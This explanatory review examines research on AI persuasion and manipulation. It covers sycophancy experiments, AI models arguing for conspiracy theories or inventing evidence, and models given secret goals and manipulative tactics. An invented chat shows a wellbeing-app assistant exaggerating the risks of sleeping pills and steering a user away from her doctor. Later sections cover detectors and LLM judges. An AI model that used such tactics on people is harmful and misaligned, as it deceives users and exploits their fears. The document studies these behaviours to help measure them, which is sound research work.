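Cheng and colleagues compared the two groups only after the exchange, and neither group talked to a neutral assistant. The study therefore does not show how far sycophancy moved people from where they started. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the non-sycophantic assistant making people less sure of themselves. In the experiment with invented conflicts, that assistant agreed with a crowd of human readers who thought the user was in the wrong. Which assistant answers still matters for a user deciding whether to apologise.

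Memory and personal profiles could strengthen such influence over time. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people sought relationship advice from an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third's had neither. The Google DeepMind researchers expected that personalisation might make people feel closer to the assistant, rely on it more and reveal more about themselves.

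People in all three groups felt closer to the assistant each day and rated it as more competent and useful, with similar increases across the groups. Personalisation did not make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first conversation, the two personalised groups were less inclined to take the assistant's advice. The assistant with a memory had no stored memories on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise may have put people off.

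People whose assistant had a memory came to share personal information at a faster rate, although they did not report doing so. After five days, they and the unpersonalised group were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before, but those whose assistant used the questionnaire did not show this drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that using a file of personal data makes an assistant seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this.

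Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but every participant talked to an assistant, so the study cannot show whether answering questions about relationships for five days would have had the same effect without one. The study measured attitudes towards assistants and advice, so it does not show whether people came to believe what the assistant said about their relationships.

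### When changing someone's mind is teaching them

An assistant can change someone's beliefs without misusing its influence. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after hearing good evidence has learned something, and few people would call that a harm. The same may be true of much political persuasion, since people have good reason to change their minds when they learn new facts. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

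One reply is to check whether people's beliefs become more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. People who update on whatever evidence an assistant offers can therefore be misled by it almost as much as they can learn from it.

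Under an instruction to use only accurate arguments, the AI raised belief in the conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when it argued for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and it often argued against the theory once it began presenting facts. GPT-5.2 behaved this way even without an instruction to be accurate. When allowed to invent evidence for a theory, it still lowered belief by 14 points on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23.

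A user could check every claim an assistant makes and still come away with a false belief. Across the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 11 points. For example, an assistant could truthfully say that aircraft leave white trails and that the US military once secretly seeded clouds over Vietnam, but leave out that the trails are mostly frozen water vapour.

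When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, the misled participants' belief fell below its starting level. One person's belief in a government plot to control behaviour through aircraft trails rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. But the correction came immediately and from the same kind of source, and a user misled outside an experiment may never receive one.

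Disclosure also helps separate the cases, because people who know that an assistant is trying to persuade them can decide how much weight to give what it says. But disclosure does not necessarily make the assistant less persuasive. Nature Asia notes that the voters in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to change their minds. Participants in one version of *Just the Facts* knew this too, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Naaman's team warned people about biased autocomplete before or after they wrote, and "nothing helped". *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a general warning before a conversation.

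A warning can also make people reject accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected misconceptions about economic policy held by 2,144 Americans. The correction was 28 per cent less effective when people first read that the model was biased against their party, because the warning made them more sceptical of it.

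## What transcripts can and cannot show about manipulation

An experiment can show that an assistant changed people's beliefs, but whether it manipulated them depends on how it did so. Philosophers disagree about which features make influence manipulative, and only some of the features they propose can be seen in a transcript.

### Definitions of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) compares the main definitions. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable choice.

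Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. An assistant that secretly favours its owner's products fits this definition well, but nagging and guilt trips do not, because the target will almost certainly notice them. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone does not hide that either.

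Another view, that manipulation bypasses reason, defines it either too narrowly or too broadly. Read literally, it covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but almost nothing a chat assistant does, since users have to read and think about its replies. A looser reading covers any influence that isn't a reason, including graphic smoking warnings and a smart suit at a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

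Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, excessive fear or too much attention to something unimportant. On this account, an assistant could manipulate a user with true statements. Still others emphasise pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with him. Joel Rudinow's definition covers both deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness.

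Many definitions also require intent. Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators want their own way and are reckless about how they get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps those that make people buy more. The algorithm could end up with a design that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers say that manipulation needs no intent, and others say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method shows people any reasons. His definition suits chat assistants because it does not depend on whether a language model can intend anything.

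Law and policy may add a requirement about effects. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that the EU's AI Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities only when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning is a harm even if it fails.

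The table shows what a chat log can contribute under each definition.

| Feature | What a transcript may show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether the assistant states its aim | Its instructions, and what the user noticed |
| Trickery | Claims that lack support or contradict each other | Whether the claims are false or leave out something important |
| Pressure | Repeated urging, guilt or warnings after a refusal | Whether the user felt pressed |
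| Exploiting weakness | A return to a fear that the user has disclosed | Whether the fear affected the decision |
| Carelessness | Missing reasons and alternatives | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Intent | Very little | Instructions, written reasoning, behaviour in other chats |
| Effect | What the user says they believe or will do | What they believed before, and what they did |

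Pressure is the easiest to identify in a transcript because it usually comes after the user has said no. Users cannot react to influence they have not noticed, so hidden influence is the hardest to identify. A user can say "Thanks, that's really helpful" after well-hidden manipulation as well as after good advice.

Because philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, some recommend working without one. Anne Barnhill argues that it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Researchers who code chats can do the same by recording features such as pressure and unsupported claims separately, and deciding later whether the word "manipulation" applies.

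### A procedure for coding chats

A study along these lines could have eight steps:

1. Choose chats without regard to how they turned out.
2. Mark the sequences, so that each offer, question or piece of advice stays together with the responses to it.
3. Record who proposes each next step, and whether the assistant needed to propose it in order to do what the user had asked.
4. Record how certain the assistant sounds and, separately, what evidence it gives. Then check its claims against outside sources.
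5. Find each place where the user refuses, doubts or changes the subject, and record what the assistant does next. Alnasser and colleagues' four layers could serve here, with an added code for whether the assistant repeats its proposal.
6. Look for counterexamples, such as chats in which the assistant could have pressed the user and didn't, or pressed just as hard for something that brought its developer no benefit.
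7. Have a second person code some of the chats without knowing which model wrote the replies, and report Cohen's kappa for each code.
8. Give the same user messages to another model, or to the same model with a different system prompt, and code those replies too.

The last step turns the study into an experiment. Coding can show that an assistant keeps returning to a paid product, but only a comparison can show whether the system prompt is the reason.

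### An invented chat about sleep

Suppose Ruth has slept badly for four months. She asks the assistant in a wellbeing app whether she should see her doctor about sleeping pills, and adds that they make her nervous because her father was an alcoholic. The assistant replies that the recommended first treatment is a talking therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, and asks whether she would like to try the app's six-week course. Ruth says she has no time for a course, and her sister takes pills and is fine. The assistant says it understands, but "most people who start sleeping pills can't stop", and with her family history she should be especially careful. It adds that the course takes only ten minutes a day.

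"Is it really most people?" Ruth asks. The assistant answers that it isn't everyone, but that Ruth has seen at home what dependence does, and offers to set up the first session for tonight. "OK, I suppose so," Ruth writes. "Should I still see my doctor?" The assistant says she can, but it would give the course the full six weeks first, and her first session is ready for nine o'clock.

A researcher might code the assistant's four replies like this:

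| Reply | Step proposed | Certainty and evidence | Response to resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Try the course | Certain; mentions a recommendation but not whose | None needed yet |
| Second | Try it for ten minutes a day | Very certain about pills; no evidence | Keeps the proposal, answers the point about time, adds a warning |
| Third | Start tonight | Withdraws "most people"; gives no better figure | Keeps the proposal, mentions her father again |
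| Fourth | Finish the course before seeing the doctor | Fairly certain; no reason given | Unclear whether Ruth was resisting |

Ruth proposed only one step, seeing her doctor, and she proposed it twice. By the end, the assistant had put it off for six weeks.

The chat could be an example of helpful guidance. Clinical guidelines generally recommend this therapy before pills for long-lasting insomnia. A family history of addiction is relevant to a drug that can cause dependence, and Ruth raised it herself. The assistant addressed her objection about time, corrected its exaggeration when she questioned it, and told her she could see her doctor. Doctors also repeat a recommendation and add reasons when a patient hesitates.

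It could also be manipulation. The assistant exaggerated a real risk to someone who had just said it frightened her. When she questioned the claim, it dropped the words "most people" but kept appealing to her fear by reminding her of her father. It then discouraged her from seeing the one person in the story who could have given her an independent opinion, although four months of poor sleep may have a medical cause. Her "I suppose so" sounds as if she is giving in.

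Medical evidence can settle whether the claim about pills was exaggerated, but choosing between the two readings would require other evidence. The company's system prompt might include instructions to sell the course, or to keep users from seeking help elsewhere. It would also matter whether the course costs money and whether Ruth knew that. An interviewer could tell her the real risk of dependence and the company's interest in the course, then ask whether she would still choose it. If she would, there is less reason to think the exaggeration changed her decision.

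How she slept afterward would not show whether the assistant manipulated her into taking the course. It might have done so even if the course cured her insomnia, since people can be manipulated for their own good.

A researcher could also replay the chat with a different system prompt. This is difficult because Ruth's later messages depend on the assistant's original replies. "Is it really most people?" makes no sense unless the assistant has made that claim. The researcher can instead keep the chat fixed up to a certain point and generate only the next reply, many times. If the assistant advises waiting six weeks in 17 of 20 final replies with the company's prompt and in two of 20 without it, the prompt is probably the cause of that advice. The comparison might still understate the prompt's influence, because both sets of final replies follow three earlier replies written with the company's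 prompt. Comparing first replies avoids this problem.

### Whether conversation analysts should code at all

Many conversation analysts would object to the table of Ruth's chat. The modern argument centers on *Coding social interaction* (Stivers, 2015), which defends formal coding. Stivers argues that conversation analysts already define types of action clearly and rely on frequency when they call a practice "common" or "rare". Coding also lets them ask whether a practice is associated with a speaker's age or attitudes, or with the outcome of a visit.

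In *CA and its heresies*, Macbeth replies that these are not CA's questions, and that CA is a way of thinking about social life, not a technique that researchers can apply to any project. He repeats Garfinkel's point that coders rely on the same everyday understanding that their codes are supposed to describe. He criticizes, for example, a study of listeners' blinks in which the researchers called a blink "long" if it lasted at least 410 milliseconds. Nobody in a conversation measures blinks that way, so the category comes from the researchers rather than the people they studied.

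The same is true of the column headed "Response to resistance". A coder has to decide that "I have no time for a course" is resistance before counting it, and the finished table does not show how the coder decided. Deppermann and Gubina (2025), in *Coding actions in social interaction*, argue that this problem is unavoidable, because a coding scheme needs clear, separate categories, while actions in talk are often ambiguous or do several things at once. For example, Ruth's "Is it really most people?" both asks for information and expresses doubt. Deppermann and Gubina also list actions that get no response as a recurrent problem. Ruth never responds to the remarks about her father, so a coder cannot tell whether she found them considerate or hurtful.

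Defenders of coding accept part of this criticism. Clayman and Heritage (2025), in *Coding Social Interaction*, build their categories from close analysis of individual cases. They then decide what counts as a case, including incomplete and mixed ones, and test the scheme before using it. Stivers and Rossi (2025), in *Finding codability*, write that coding is valuable to conversation analysts only if it follows what the participants themselves treat as important.

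That condition works for offers and refusals, which the other party usually responds to in some way, but not for a confident claim without evidence, because the user may not notice that the evidence is missing. Analysts looking for hidden influence therefore have to use some categories that the participants did not use, and justify them separately.

A count cannot replace the analysis of a case, as Macbeth argues, but a single chat, however closely someone reads it, cannot show whether one assistant presses users more often than another. A count needs the right comparison. *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation* (Schegloff, 1993) discusses the numerator, the denominator and the kind of talk the data come from. If an assistant repeats its advice after a refusal 30 times in 1,000 chats, that is a low rate if users refused 900 times and a very high one if they refused 35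 times.

### Testing models for manipulation

Several benchmarks test models' replies for manipulation. DarkBench (2025) gives models single prompts and checks the replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and tactics to keep users talking. PersuSafety (2025) tests whether models refuse to carry out unethical persuasion, and OpenDeception (2026) has models talk to simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues, who review these tests, object that manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's mind, and the tests involve no people. A single-prompt test like DarkBench also doesn't show what a model does after a user refuses.

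Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. One group then talked to a model with a secret goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group's model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

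An LLM judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent without them.

The version of the model instructed to manipulate used the tactics more than three times as often as the version without those instructions, but it was not reliably more effective. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but not at reversing one. On health, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did, while the other version was less likely than the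 cards to strengthen people's preferences. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health study, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

These comparisons do not show how many people the model manipulated. A conversation can change more minds than a set of cards because the model can answer questions, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success includes ordinary persuasion. The comparison between the two versions of the model is more informative because both groups had a conversation. It suggests that much of the model's influence did not depend on the listed tactics.

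The researchers also checked which tactics were associated with changes of mind. Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged others or made people distrust their surroundings. Appeals to fear and guilt may not work, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting, in which case resistance would explain both the tactic and its failure. The judge labelled the tactics in each reply but did not record whether the participant had just objected. The fifth step of the coding procedure would record this.

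A label such as "appeal to fear" may also cover fair warnings. One of the policies was police use of facial recognition, and the study's own cards included a warning that the technology had put innocent people in jail. The same warning from a model may frighten people with good reason. Telling a fair warning from an exaggerated one requires knowing the facts about facial recognition as well as reading the wording.

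The model used manipulative tactics more often in artificial conversations than with real people, so tests with simulated users may give a misleading rate. Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to an action on health and policy, although their beliefs had strengthened less. So a person who agrees to sign a petition at the end of a chat has not necessarily come to believe in it.

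### Rare cases and false alarms

A detector that does well in a laboratory can still fail on ordinary chats, because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose that 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million chats, or 1,140, are manipulative. (The percentage is illustrative, borrowed from Sharma and colleagues' rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs, which is not a rate of manipulation.) Suppose also that a detector catches 90 per cent of the manipulative chats (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99 per cent of the rest (its specificity).

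| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,026 | 14,989 | 16,015 |
| Not flagged | 114 | 1,483,871 | 1,483,985 |
| Total | 1,140 | 1,498,860 | 1,500,000 |

Only 1,026 of the 16,015 flagged chats, or about 6 per cent, are manipulative. On a test set in which half the chats were manipulative, 99 per cent of the same detector's flags would be right. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.93 per cent for even half of its flags on the 1.5 million chats to be right.

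A researcher who treated every flag as correct would report that about 1.1 per cent of chats are manipulative, 14 times the true rate. Subtracting the expected false alarms would correct the estimate only if the detector's specificity were known precisely. If it were 98.9 per cent instead of 99, the detector would raise about 1,500 more false alarms, more than the total number of real cases. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 hand-checked harmless chats.

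Reading chats at random would not help much either, because a sample of 1,000 would contain no manipulative chat nearly half the time. Reading all 16,015 flagged chats would take one person about 33 working weeks at five minutes each, and privacy rules may not allow it.

A second detector could check the first one's flags. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 86 per cent of the chats that both flagged would be manipulative. If it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, the figure would be only about 11 per cent. Adding another LLM judge therefore helps greatly only if it makes different mistakes.

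### Judges that resemble the models they judge

LLM judges may well share mistakes with each other and with the models whose chats they label. In the largest studies of real chats, Claude models rated Claude's conversations and GPT-4o labelled ChatGPT's.

Models trained on similar text can make the same factual errors. If the model that advised Ruth overstated the dangers of sleeping pills because of its training, a judge model from the same family might make the same error and mark the warning as accurate. Models trained on similar human ratings may also favor the same kinds of replies. If raters rewarded warm agreement, a judge model may accept flattery as good service. Testing is needed to find out how often this happens, and the overlap in training alone does not show that the published labels are wrong.

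Researchers usually check a judge by comparing some of its labels with human ones, which gives an overall error rate. A judge could have a low overall error rate and still miss more manipulation in replies from its own model family. To detect this, researchers would need human labels for replies from several families. They could also insert a manipulative reply of a known kind into ordinary chats and count how often each judge finds it. Human coders need similar checks, since someone who distrusts AI companies may be quick to see manipulation in Ruth's chat.

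Using a judge from another company creates a privacy problem. Karnam and colleagues point out that their judge, GPT-4o, belongs to the same family of models that participants had already shared their chats with. Another company's model might have made mistakes that were more independent, but using it would have meant showing people's health worries and family quarrels to a company they had never dealt with. Researchers can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

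### Patterns across many chats, and access to them

Some kinds of manipulation would not show in any single chat. Suppose Ruth's app mentions its course once in each of 40 conversations about different subjects. Each mention might seem reasonable, and only someone with all 40 would see the repetition. Or suppose the app recommends the course mainly to people who say they are lonely, whether or not they sleep badly. Ruth's full history would not reveal that, because the pattern appears only when users are compared. The website algorithm in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is even harder to detect, because the evidence is in the versions it rejected.

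No outside researcher can look for all of these patterns in ordinary use, because each source of chats lacks something. Anthropic holds the full text of its users' conversations, but Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one chat to the next. They also noticed during development that the model's summaries did not always match the chats. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, they used rated chats to study changes over the year.

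Anyone can read WildChat, but Karnam and colleagues found that only 837 of its more than 2.6 million users were active enough to qualify for their own study. The donated histories are much fuller, but the researchers promised not to share the chats with third parties and to delete them within three years of finishing the study. These promises are sensible given how private the material is, but they prevent other analysts from checking the labels against the chats.

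One advantage of donated transcripts over a company's logs is that researchers can ask the donors questions. Ruth could say whether she knew the app sold the course, what she had believed about sleeping pills before the chat, and whether she ever went to see her doctor.
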